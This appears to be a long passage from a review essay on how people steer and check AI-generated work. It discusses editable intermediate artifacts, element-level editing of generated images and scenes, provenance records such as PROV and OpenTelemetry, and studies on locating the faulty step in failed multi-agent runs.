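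The model was about 2.5 times as likely to get the right data with TempoQL as with SQL, even though it had just learned TempoQL from the prompt. The second row matters more for control, because wrong data looks like a success, unlike an error. Among the queries that ran, about 98% returned the right data in TempoQL and 47% in SQL.

TempoQL's designers also chose the requests, which may have suited their language, and newer models probably write better SQL. Still, the result suggests that making an artifact easier for people to read can also make the model's work more accurate. TempoQL queries contained 5.9 times fewer code tokens (names, symbols and other basic units) than the equivalent SQL, so the model had fewer places to make a mistake.

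Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the system's usability, so their paper doesn't show whether clinicians read the queries correctly. The three case studies of the original Tempo don't show this either, because data scientists did most of the work with queries. Subject experts mainly reacted to a different display, which listed groups of cases that a model treated unusually.

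That display changed what the teams built. A team at one start-up wanted to predict whether people would return to a browser tab. They compared a model that predicted returns after at least five minutes with one that predicted returns after at least an hour. After seeing which users each model picked out, a product manager suggested a window of one to five hours, which fitted the product better and was about as predictable. In a project on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, an analyst noticed that a model was mostly predicting a drug for patients who had already received it, so the analyst excluded those patients and built a new model.

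A third team wanted to predict which home-care patients would return to hospital. Their first model had an AUC of only 0.585. A pharmacy expert pointed out that it relied on obvious predictors such as heart failure, and suggested looking for preventable causes within each disease. But a model limited to patients with kidney disease had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. The team never found a version that worked, but they learned this from rough prototypes rather than a finished product.

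A readable query can still mislead by leaving something out. An assistant might search for a drug under one name and miss another. A clinician can notice that ten questions about kidney injury never mention surgery, but is less likely to notice that a query is missing one code when the database has thousands.

### Forms that people can edit

The form of an intermediate result also determines how much of it a user can change at once. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 systems and compares the forms in which they store unfinished work. A flat image is easy to look at, but moving one object is much easier in a drawing stored as separate objects. The editing tools have to match the form, because dividing the work into objects gives users little extra control if they can only regenerate everything. HACHI has this problem, since its questions are separate items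 but the user can change them only by rerunning the agent.

*Keyframer* (Tseng, Cheng and Nichols, 2024) shows that code can sometimes be a good intermediate result. In this research prototype from Apple, the user uploads a drawing and describes how it should move, and GPT-4 writes code to animate it. Users can edit the code directly or through a panel of ordinary controls, such as a colour picker. Changes in either place appear in the other, and the animation updates immediately. The code wasn't especially short, at about 90 lines on average for a final animation, but it was usable because people could see what each line did to the picture.

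Of 13 people who tried Keyframer, nine edited the generated code, including four of the six with little or no programming experience. They edited about a quarter of the model's designs. One participant said that prompting got them "95% of the way there" and that they preferred to do the rest by hand. The study had no comparison tool, so it doesn't show whether editing improved the animations. Animations are also unusually easy to check by eye, whereas a user who changed a line in the tuition script would see a new number and have no way to tell whether it was right.

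Data analysis needs some other way to make the effect of each step visible. *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that represents an analysis as boxes joined by arrows. The diagram looks like a plan graph, but each box also holds working code and shows its output. Users can read a box at three levels: a short summary, a list of requirements in plain language, and the code. If they change one level, Flowco warns that the others may no longer match and offers to update them. It then revises the boxes that depend on the changed one. Users can lock a box they are happy with, and the model can then warn about a conflict but can't change the box.

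Users can also write checks in plain language, which Flowco turns into code. In the paper's worked example, a researcher estimates the average beak length of a finch species by resampling the data many times. The researcher doesn't say how many, and the model chooses 1,000. A check requiring at least 5,000 samples then fails, which reveals the choice. This works well for someone who knows what to expect, but a user who hadn't thought about the number of samples would be unlikely to write the check. Flowco can also suggest checks, but those come from a model that may overlook the same thing.

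Twelve students tried Flowco after a short tutorial. They built graphs of five to ten boxes, and all said the output matched what they wanted. Two ran into coding errors that Flowco couldn't fix. The study had no control group, and Freund and colleagues warn that Flowco doesn't check whether a statistical method suits the data, so a student could be happy with an invalid analysis. Some participants also expected larger graphs to get messy. The same concern applies to DocuCraft, a similar canvas for turning documents into reports and slides. *Doc To The Future* (Thoravi Kumaravel, 2026) demonstrates DocuCraft through a usage scenario and doesn't test it on larger projects.

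### Editing the model's assumptions

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of intermediate artifacts, reported in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Participants typed 36 prompts just to correct assumptions the model had made, often after working out those assumptions from its code. This suggested showing people the assumptions directly, as text they could edit.

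They built two systems that did this with GPT-4 Turbo. The stepwise system handled one small step at a time, showing its assumptions and then the code and result before moving on. The phasewise system covered the whole task in three phases: all the assumptions about the data and output, then a plan, then the code. For comparison, a chat system listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

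Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each system. The researchers chose tasks that the model always got wrong without help. One task was to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea, and the model left out products listed under the company's sub-brands. Participants had to say when they thought the answer was correct, and received a hint if an error remained.

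| Measure (36 tasks per system) | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after a participant declared a task finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average minutes per task | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two new systems and found it easier to check results and fix mistakes. The number of hints fell from 13 to eight, but neither this difference nor the one in completion times was statistically significant. The drop in hints is encouraging, and a larger study might confirm it. On this evidence, editable assumptions improved people's sense of control more clearly than they improved the results. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that future work should measure actual control.

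Unlike the chat system, the new systems also let people edit the code and ask side questions about it, so even the feeling of control may not have come entirely from the assumptions. Participants still relied heavily on reading the code. Because all of them could program, the study can't show whether people like Art would benefit.

Their comments do suggest how editable text might help. One said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the chat system they would "just go with it". Another felt less afraid of changing something when it was only a couple of lines, much like the users of *AI Chains*. Others preferred the chat system because they didn't have to fit their thoughts into a structure.

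Participants disliked losing their work. If they edited a late step and then changed an early one, the system regenerated everything after the early step and dropped the late edit from the current version. Some therefore avoided changing early assumptions even when they wanted to. Flowco's locks are one way to address this. Another is to record which results depend on which, so that the system regenerates only what a change affects.

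Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that more edits could be a sign that an artifact supports people's reasoning, but relying on this would be risky. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people's edits made correct plans worse, and a confusing artifact might attract many edits. HACHI's most valuable correction began when someone read two words and asked how the model could know about the bleed.

### Whether a correct black box would be better

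Sivaraman and colleagues argue that users most need to be involved in three situations: when the problem is unclear, when expert intuition should shape the process, and when people will believe the result only if they accept the method. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that reviewing intermediate results takes time and a pipeline that simply gave the right answer might serve users better. With such a pipeline, developers could test the methods once and users could concentrate on the result.

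The first situation is the most convincing, because a pipeline can't correctly answer a question the user hasn't settled. "Average tuition" has no right answer until someone chooses which price to average. If the request had specified published out-of-state prices for undergraduates this year, a well-tested black box would be the better tool, and an intermediate table would mostly waste the user's time.

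The case for involving experts is likely to weaken as models learn more of what experts know. A current model might well recognize that a brain bleed gives away the diagnosis. But experts also make choices that medical knowledge doesn't settle, such as how much accuracy to give up at one hospital to improve it at another.

The third situation doesn't always require the user to review anything. Art needs to be able to defend his method before he publishes, but a colleague could examine it for him. Someone who uses an established test every day doesn't have to revalidate it.

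Leaving validation to developers also works only if they measure the right thing. In the brain-injury project, the version with the leak had the highest AUC of the four, so a developer who checked only AUC would have chosen it.

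## Changing single elements of a generated result

Users often discover a problem only in the finished result, when they want to keep almost everything else. Element-level control lets them select one part of a result and change it without changing the rest. This is especially hard with generated pictures, because the user sees objects while the image model works from a prompt that the user may not have written.

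In *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with ten environment designers, who create the settings for games and films. The designers usually typed a short request, had a language model expand it into a long prompt, and gave that to an image model. Unlike the people in the DALL-E 3 experiment, they could read the expanded prompt. But seven of the ten had trouble telling which words had produced which part of the picture, so they changed a passage and generated a new image, hoping the change would work. One said the new image often made them doubt that they had edited the right part.

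The designers could also edit the picture itself by inpainting, which means marking a region and having a model repaint only that. Seven designers found that the new patch often clashed with the rest of the picture. Its lighting, style or proportions might be wrong, or the new object might belong to a different historical period.

### Tracing a region to its words

GenTune is a prototype that lets designers start from the picture and find the words to change. For a European street scene from the 1930s, it works as follows:

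1. A language model expands the request into a prompt with six parts: theme, art style, content, lighting, colour and shot angle. An image model draws four pictures, and the designer picks one.
2. A language model extracts labels from the content part, such as "Vintage Cars".
3. The designer clicks on a car or draws a box around it, and another model finds its outline.
4. The software crops the picture around the car and darkens everything outside the outline. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, then ranks the labels. The designer can accept the best match or step through the alternatives.
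5. The designer types "Replace with Vintage Electrical Tram" and can add a reference picture. A language model rewrites the passage of the prompt that belongs to the label.
6. The image model redraws the whole picture from the new prompt with the same seed, or a second image model repaints only the selected region. A mixed mode produces two pictures of each kind.

The seed is a number that fixes the random noise an image model starts from. If the seed stays the same and the prompt changes only slightly, the new picture usually resembles the old one.

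In the example, replacing the cars with a tram also added overhead wires that nobody had asked for. This is a fault under a strict definition of element-level control, but an electric tram without wires would look wrong, and one designer was pleased because they hadn't thought of adding them. Wang and colleagues deliberately favoured a coherent scene over an exact copy of the remaining pixels.

CLIP finds the label that best describes the selected region, but those may not be the words that made the image model draw it. The difference hardly matters for a car and the label "Vintage Cars", but it does in more crowded pictures.

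### Ratings of control and measured control

The main study of GenTune did not directly test element-level control. It measured neither how often the selected part changed as the user intended nor how much of the rest changed with it.

The GenTune study involved 20 designers, 15 of them professionals. Each used both GenTune and a system that offered editing by chat and ordinary inpainting. With each system, they made one global change and three local ones to a picture, following instructions like those a client might give, with at most two attempts per change. Both systems showed the full prompt, so the comparison tests GenTune's links between prompt and picture and its new ways of editing, rather than access to the prompt.

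Participants rated GenTune significantly higher for understanding the prompt, for controllability and for the effectiveness of their edits (by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale). They also tried it on their own projects, and for control, 85% preferred it to their usual tools.

Participants were also faster and made fewer attempts with GenTune, averaging 9.2 minutes and 5.3 attempts, compared with 12.5 minutes and 6.8 attempts with the other system. Four changes need at least four attempts, so GenTune cut the extra attempts from 2.8 to 1.3. This is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues don't report a significance test for either difference. The attempt count also doesn't distinguish someone who succeeded on a second attempt from someone who gave up after it. One participant used every attempt with the comparison system and still failed at two of the four changes, but there is no failure count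 for the whole group.

Similarly, the study did not measure participants' understanding. Before each change, they had to identify the part of the prompt that matched the element. The study reports how easy they found this, but not how often they were right.

Three designers from two studios then used GenTune for three days on commercial projects. One finished a job in two hours that he or she had expected to take eight. This comparison rests on one designer's estimate, and all three had worked with the researchers before. Both studios kept using GenTune afterwards and had made more than 40 environments with it by the time of publication. This is better evidence, since a studio has little reason to keep a tool that slows it down.

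The same designer needed more than 20 images to add a giant robot to a scene. The client had already approved the layout, and adding the robot through the prompt changed too much of it.

### Entangled elements and elements nobody requested

The robot was hard to add because the image model draws all the elements of a picture together from one prompt, so changing the words for one element can alter the others. When one participant added a straw rope to a Japanese shrine, the shrine remained but the gate in front of it disappeared. Another participant lost a building they liked.

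A label can also cover more than the user selected. One designer wanted to replace a single blackboard with a painting, and GenTune replaced every blackboard in the picture. Wang and colleagues suggest highlighting all the regions that belong to a label before the user edits it, which would have shown the designer that the edit would affect every blackboard. In a laboratory scene full of bottles and specimens, several labels seemed plausible for the same object, and the designer couldn't tell which was right.

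Inpainting avoided some of these problems. It added the rope without removing the gate, and participants chose it for 33 of the 80 changes they made with GenTune. But a later redraw can erase a repainted patch, so designers had to make broad changes through the prompt first and repaint details last.

Image models also add objects that the prompt never mentions. GenTune takes all its labels from the prompt, so for such an object it can only rank the closest labels, none of which fits. If the user edits one of those, something else in the picture may change. Repainting the region still works, but it doesn't show the user where the object came from.

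### What counts as an element

An element can be a property of the picture, such as its colour palette, as well as an object in it. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) describes tools that split a designer's intent into parts such as images, colours and descriptive tags, so the designer can keep the same palette while changing something else.

*DesignWeaver* (Tao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for novices, who often lack the vocabulary to describe what they want. The tool arranges tags in rows called dimensions, such as style or material. Clicking "minimalist" adds a matching phrase to the prompt. A model also suggests tags based on what appears in each generated picture. This partly addresses GenTune's problem with unrequested elements, because the tags can come from the picture as well as the prompt. But a tag describes a quality of the whole design, and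 changing it produces new pictures rather than an edited version of the old one.

In Tao and colleagues' study of 52 novices designing a dining chair, those using DesignWeaver produced more varied images than those using a plain prompt box. Experts who didn't know which tool each person had used also rated the DesignWeaver group's designs as more novel. But people can feel more in control of the request without getting more control over the result. Users rated DesignWeaver higher for turning ideas into prompts and refining them, yet some were frustrated with the results, apparently because their precise requests made them expect equally precise pictures.

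Words are also a clumsy way to specify position and size. "Make the building a little bit larger" doesn't specify how much larger. *Brickify* (Shi, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) replaces much of the prompt with tokens that designers take from reference pictures. A designer might draw a box around an owl to make a subject token, then move and resize it on a canvas. A colour linked to the owl applies only to the owl, while an unlinked colour applies to the whole picture. An "imaginative" token marks a place where the model may invent details, and the token's size sets how much. This gives users some control over unrequested elements before they appear.

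Twelve experienced designers described target pictures with Brickify and with written prompts, then adjusted their descriptions to match a second version of each picture. Three outside raters found the Brickify descriptions much clearer about size and position, and somewhat clearer about colour and style. Adjusting a complex description took 181 seconds with Brickify and 309 with written prompts, but creating the first description was no faster with Brickify.

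Those are measurements rather than ratings of how people felt, but they cover only how well people expressed themselves, because Shi and colleagues had switched image generation off for the comparison. When participants later used the full system, the image model often left out subjects if there were more than three or if they overlapped heavily. Some participants removed subjects from their designs to suit the model. It was Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now very old, so current models would probably follow the same arrangement much better.

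Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023), in *DirectGPT*, dealt with text, code and simple drawings made of separate shapes. The user selects a few words, for example, and types "synonym". If S is the selection and A and B are the text before and after it, the edit is:

A + S + B → A + S′ + B

The language model receives A and B as context but returns only the replacement, S′. Ordinary software inserts it, so A and B can't change. This guarantee applies only to selections. Users can also refer to an object by dragging it into a prompt, as in "draw a black line from here to there", but such a prompt may change the whole document.

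| System | What the user selects | What the system changes | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenTune | An object in the picture | The words for that object, or only its region | May change after a redraw; stays the same after repainting |
| DesignWeaver | A quality, such as "minimalist" | The prompt | May change in the new pictures |
| Brickify | A subject, style or colour from a reference picture | The arrangement of tokens | Other tokens stay, but the new picture may differ |
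| DirectGPT | Words, code or shapes | Only the selection | Stays identical |

DirectGPT also has the strongest measurements of control. Twelve people made specified edits with both DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT, each running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With DirectGPT they worked 50% faster, wrote 50% fewer prompts and were 25% more successful. Three of every four tasks were local edits, such as replacing five words with synonyms, and DirectGPT is best at edits of this kind. Newer models are also better at leaving text unchanged when told to, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

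### Text, code and 3D scenes

Keeping the rest of a document identical is useful only if the rest is still correct after the edit. Suppose the user selects $12,000 in the tuition table and types "use the out-of-state price". A tool like DirectGPT could change that cell to $38,000, but the university would stay at the bottom of the ranking and still be described in the text as one of the most affordable. The second state university would also keep its resident price. Similarly, renaming a function in one place breaks every line of code that still uses the old name. Targeted revision of plans failed for a similar reason.

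A tool like GenTune could instead trace the $12,000 to the words "resident prices" in the instructions for the extraction step. Changing those words would correct the figures for both universities, and rerunning the later steps would correct the ranking and the text. The behaviour that spoiled the picture with the blackboards would help here. But a number doesn't resemble the instruction that produced it, so a model like CLIP couldn't link the two. The tool would need a record of the run.

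Wang and colleagues say their approach applies to programming, video and other multi-step pipelines. This is plausible, but their only evidence from outside environment design is one participant who used GenTune for a character.

3D scenes are more promising because their objects exist separately in the software. *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphics tools, distinguishes editable programs and scenes from rendered pictures and videos. It lists ways for an agent to revise its work, including regenerating everything, patching selected components and restoring an earlier state. In a street scene stored as a 3D model, the user can replace a car with a tram and bring the car back if the tram doesn't work.

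Separate objects still depend on one another. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Cinematize from Unreal*, describe CineU, a system that turns instructions into code for Unreal Engine, a program for building games and films. It treats the possible size of an edit as a matter of what else must remain true:

- Changing an object's material can leave its shape and the timing of the scene alone.
- Replacing a character may require a new position, so that its feet touch the ground, and may also affect its animation and the camera's framing.
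- Changing a walking animation means adjusting how far the character moves, or its feet will slide.
- A dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while its lens zooms, needs both changes together.

CineU records these dependencies, so it can update the linked parts and leave the rest unchanged. In such a system, the tram's overhead wires would be an explicit dependency, whereas an image model might or might not add them.

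Song and colleagues tested local changes mainly as a way for CineU to repair its own errors. The system completed 47.8% of tasks when it repaired only the function at fault, and 38.1% when it regenerated all the code. Without the system's checks, completion fell to 16.8%, so checking mattered more than keeping repairs local. In the test of damaged plans, regenerating everything worked best. One likely reason for the difference is that CineU can run the code and inspect the scene before it makes a repair. The evidence for edits that users request is limited to examples, so it's unclear how often the dependencies are complete enough to prevent a bad edit.

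### Elements that pass through several stages

Before animating a film, animators develop an idea, write a script, design characters and settings, and draw a storyboard, which shows the film shot by shot. A change to a character at one of these stages can affect all the others. *AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended element-level control to this kind of project. Several members of the team had also worked on GenTune.

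AnimAgents has an orchestrator called the Core Agent and four specialized agents for ideas, scripts, design and art. Each stage has its own board. When a user makes a request, the Core Agent writes a task description, adds relevant results from earlier stages and passes it to a specialized agent. The Core Agent then checks the result, sends it back for revision if necessary, and places it on the board as a block.

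In AnimAgents, the user can select a whole block or one element in it, such as a character or story event, and ask for a change. The system saves the change as a new version or branch and keeps the old one. One user, who was planning a film about a "dream architect", decided after seeing the character designs to make one of the character's experiences darker. They returned to the ideas board and started a new branch, and the scripting agent then worked from the revised story and the existing designs.

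Sixteen professional animators and directors used both AnimAgents and a single-agent system built on the same models. The single agent could generate several images at once, but it put them all on one board and left text in the chat. Participants rated AnimAgents significantly higher for consistency, finding earlier work and revising results. They also finished faster with AnimAgents, averaging 34.4 minutes instead of 39.6. The difference in ratings for "full creative control" was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), partly because the Core Agent sometimes gave a request to the wrong agent. One participant asked for a key image of the film and received a character design.

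Message logs are a possible measure of actual control. The share of messages that asked for a revision fell from 40% with the single agent to 30% with AnimAgents. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from correcting details to directing the work. But participants made almost as many revisions with AnimAgents (8.2 per task, compared with 8.9), and seven of the 16 made more. The share fell mainly because people sent more messages overall, including more than twice as many about the workflow. Some of those messages probably reflect better direction, and others the work of managing more agents. The logs don't show how often a revision changed the selected part as intended.

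The Core Agent decides which agent gets a task, what information to pass on and whether a result is good enough to show. Yet one participant said that it "never makes decisions on its own". Its requests for approval seem to have hidden these decisions, so a user could feel in control without knowing about them.

Four professionals then used AnimAgents for a week on their own projects. A director working on a one-minute laptop advertisement produced several storyboards in a day instead of a week. Two freelancers found AnimAgents useful for planning stages they usually rushed or skipped.

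AnimAgents was much less useful to a director developing an original series. She liked the help with organizing the project, but the story outlines lacked believable causes, such as an event that could make a character turn dark. The pictures also weren't detailed or consistent enough for her studio. Selecting and revising an element doesn't help much if the model can't produce a good version of it. AnimAgents used small language models from 2025, so current models might do better, but the distinctive artistic style she also wanted may be harder to get.

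When a user revised a character's design near the end of a project, AnimAgents updated the design but not the earlier story decisions that the change affected, so the user had to correct those by hand. The single-agent system adapted more easily to unexpected changes, but its results were less consistent from stage to stage. AnimAgents keeps a clear history of each block within a board, but users found it harder to follow a result from one board to another.

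## Tracing a result back to the step that caused it

Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the steps, inputs and decisions that produced it. A user can't do this from the result alone, because "tuition: $12,000" looks the same whichever price it refers to. The pipeline has to keep a record as it runs. For each step, a useful record contains:

- an identifier, and the identifier of the step's parent (whatever started it)
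- the inputs, and where each one came from
- the output
- the version of the model or tool
- the time
- any change that a person made

Part of such a record for one state university might look like this. All four steps have the same parent, the run itself.

| Step | Input | Model or tool | Output | Time | Human edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | The university's name | Search tool 2.3 | Saved copy of the fee page | 10:02 | None |
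| 2. Extract | Output of step 1, and the instruction "copy the tuition for each programme" | Model A, May version | $12,000 for every programme | 10:03 | None |
| 3. Calculate | Output of step 2 | Script, version 7 | Average of $12,000, the lowest of the ten | 10:05 | None |
| 4. Write | Output of step 3 | Model A, May version | "The cheapest of the ten" | 10:06 | User changed "cheapest" to "most affordable" at 10:15 |

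Someone who doubts the $12,000 can work backwards from the report. Step four took the figure from step three, which averaged its inputs correctly. The saved page lists $12,000 for residents and $38,000 for everyone else, but step two passed on only one price per programme, so the second price was lost there. The model followed its instruction, which didn't mention residency, so the instruction needs to change.

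This only works if the record is fairly complete. Without the saved page, the user would have to check the live website, which may have changed. Without the instruction, they couldn't tell whether the model had disobeyed it. And without the last column, they might blame the model for a phrase they wrote themselves.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of such records called PROV, short for provenance. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as the fee page or the price table. An activity is something that happens over time, such as the extraction. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, an organization or a piece of software.

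PROV connects these with a fixed set of relations. In the tuition example, the extraction *used* the fee page, the price table *was generated by* the extraction, and the table *was derived from* the page. The model could also have acted on behalf of another agent, the developer's company. A user can follow these relations to trace a figure back to its source. But PROV predates language models and has no standard fields for prompts or model settings. It can record that one table is a revision of another, or that a table has expired, but it doesn't specify which version later steps should use.

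OpenTelemetry is an open standard that developers use to monitor running software. It represents a run as a trace of spans. Each span is one timed operation with its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent span. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add shared names for details such as the type of operation, the model requested, the model that generated the response, the tool called and the number of tokens used.

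As of late 2025, those conventions were still under development. They advised software not to record prompts and outputs by default, since these can be long and may contain private information, though developers could turn recording on. A default trace of the tuition run could therefore show that the extraction took four seconds and used 3,000 tokens, but not that it returned $12,000. Parent links also don't necessarily show where a span's data came from, because a span's parent is the operation that started it. If an orchestrator starts all four steps, the parent links lead back to the orchestrator, and none leads from the ranking to the price table.

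Leaving agents' inputs out of the logs makes faults much harder to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with each agent's full input, output and tool logs, plus a description of the system. The researchers asked a model to find the step responsible for each failure. It was right 30% of the time with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system description. They also examined an earlier collection of 184 failures that recorded only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause.

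### Marking later results as out of date

After the user corrects step two, the ranking and the report still contain figures based on the old prices. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes a data model that keeps track of such outdated figures. Each intermediate artifact has an identity, a role (such as "price table"), a scope where it applies, a list of the artifacts it depends on, and a status.

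Tracing a result back to its cause relies mainly on three ideas. *Lineage* records which step produced an artifact, which later steps used it, and which version it replaced. *Currentness* means that software can look up the version that later steps should use for a given role and scope. *Supersession* means that a new version replaces an old one, and the old one stays in the history but is no longer current.

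Suppose the user changes the instruction for step two to "copy the out-of-state price":

| Artifact | Before the change | When step two has rerun | When later steps have rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee pages | Version 1 is current | Version 1 is current | Version 1 is current |
| Price table | Version 1 is current | Version 2 replaces version 1 | Version 2 is current |
| Ranking | Version 1 is current | Version 1 is out of date | Version 2 is current |
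| Report | Version 1 is current | Version 1 is out of date | Version 2 is current |

A new artifact should not always replace an old one. The user may want one price comparison for residents and another for everyone else. If each has its own scope, both price tables can be current. If two price tables are marked current in the same scope, the software should report a conflict instead of silently choosing one.

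A companion paper, *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026), explains how software can work out which steps to rerun. It gives each step *v* a fingerprint:

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ : u is a step that v depends on})

Here σᵥ is the step's specification, including its instructions, xᵥ stands for its inputs, and h is a function that turns all of this into a short code. Each fingerprint depends on those of the steps before it, so a new instruction at step two changes k₂, k₃ and k₄ but not k₁. The software can keep the fee pages and rerun the rest.

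The fingerprint doesn't depend on what a step produces. Rewording the instruction would therefore rerun the later steps even if every price stayed the same. If a university raised its fees, nothing would look out of date until someone ran the search again. The method also relies on a complete list of dependencies. If the writing step read the fee pages directly and nobody had recorded this, a new copy of the pages might not trigger a rewrite.

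The data model comes with worked examples but no experiment. The companion paper reports a small experiment in which GPT-5.2 updated a policy memo about expanding telehealth. There were two tasks, and each method was run three times on each task. In the first task, the new information was about staff recruitment and had nothing to do with the memo. The dependency-based system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. A model given the old memo and all the current sources rewrote the memo every time, and added irrelevant recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the model was told exactly what had changed, it added recruitment material in all three.

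In the second task, someone added a budget limit to the criteria behind the memo. Every method's final memo respected the limit, but only the dependency-based system kept the intermediate artifacts fully consistent with the memo. It scored 1.0 for consistency, against 0.5 for the others, but was slower, taking 74 seconds compared with 31 to 39.

This is weak evidence, because only the dependency-based system received the dependency graph and a plan of what to rerun. A system given a graph in which a memo doesn't depend on recruitment will naturally leave the memo unchanged. Testing whether a system can build a correct graph for a real project would be harder and more informative. Still, the second task illustrates a real danger for users, because someone who read only the final memo wouldn't have known that the criteria or plan behind it were out of date.

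### Recording which agent made or repaired an error

A record can also show whether later agents fix earlier mistakes or add new ones. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied this in three-agent pipelines that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three tests: PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (general exam questions).

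Because the correct answers were known, software could classify every handoff. An agent repaired an error if it turned a wrong answer into the right one, and introduced an error if it did the opposite.

| Model | Repaired as executor | Introduced as executor | Repaired as critic | Introduced as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
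| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

Barrak says these rates cover all the experiments and doesn't say what they are percentages of. But they match the published scores exactly if each is a share of all the AGIEval questions that a model handled in that role. On that reading, the planners got 377 of 2,104 answers wrong, later agents corrected 179 answers and spoiled 30, and 228 final answers were wrong. The later agents were more useful than the table suggests, because most of the answers they received were already right.

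The table also can't show which model is best at repairs. Claude's high repair rate as an executor is partly due to how many errors it had the chance to fix. In one of its three pipelines it followed GPT-4o, which got 40% of AGIEval questions wrong as a planner. Gemini was never the executor after GPT-4o.

Barrak concluded that most unrepaired failures began with the planner, but the rule for assigning blame makes that conclusion likely. If all three agents answer wrongly, the planner gets the blame, even if the question was too hard for any of them or the executor made a separate mistake.

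Barrak also credited the structured, traceable handoffs with large gains in accuracy. On PythonIO, a chain of three Claude agents scored 61% with simple handoffs and 98% with traceable ones. But Claude as the planner was already right 96% of the time before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the handoffs, perhaps a better prompt for the first agent.

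The traceable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models. The median delay ranged from about two seconds in light set-ups to 20–25 seconds in heavy ones. Three Gemini agents scored 93.5% on AGIEval, while Gemini alone scored 92.4%. The two tied on PythonIO, and the pipeline gained less than a point on LogiQA. Barrak recommended Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, which is cheaper than three Geminis but only equalled Gemini alone on AGIEval. These models are old now, and multiple-choice questions test little of the open-ended work that might justify a pipeline. On this evidence, the reason to keep a record is that it makes errors easier to locate, though Barrak needed to know the right answers to locate them.

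### How well software finds the faulty step

Automated failure attribution uses software to find the agent and step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first dataset for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Who&When is the output-only collection that Chen and colleagues examined.

In the dataset, a step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the responsible step. Three experts identified this step by reading the logs and discussing uncertain cases.

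GPT-4o did badly at first. The best way of prompting it to name the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best way of prompting it to name the step was right 14.2% of the time. Results have improved a lot since then:

| Method | Short logs, up to ten steps | Longer logs | Errors inserted on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4o, checking one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 8% | – |
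| EMFA, a specialized method | 50% | 33% | – |
| Best recent models with plain prompts | 52% | 39% | – |
| RecordRoute, trained on labelled failures | 37% | 27% | 91% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which traces how information passed from step to step and looks for errors that spread and loops that made no progress. It then uses a model to judge whether fixing each suspected cause would have prevented the failure. With GPT-4o, an old model, this analysis more than doubled accuracy on short logs and quadrupled it on longer ones.

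Newer models do about as well without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to find the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on longer ones. Judging by the percentages, they tested only 28 of the longer logs, so a score of 39% would mean 11 correct answers, and small differences mean little. Naming the agent responsible was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly in 82% of the longer logs.

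The 91% result comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small program on Who&When Pro, a much larger dataset, to recognize faulty steps from their wording. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This labels the faulty step more reliably than an expert's judgement does. But the program found only 27% of faulty steps in natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, even after training on other examples from it.

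Inserted errors may be easier to find because the insertion leaves traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. It couldn't compare steps, so it couldn't detect, for example, that an agent claimed to have found a book it hadn't found. It still identified the faulty step in all 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro and 95% of 3,276 runs from another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

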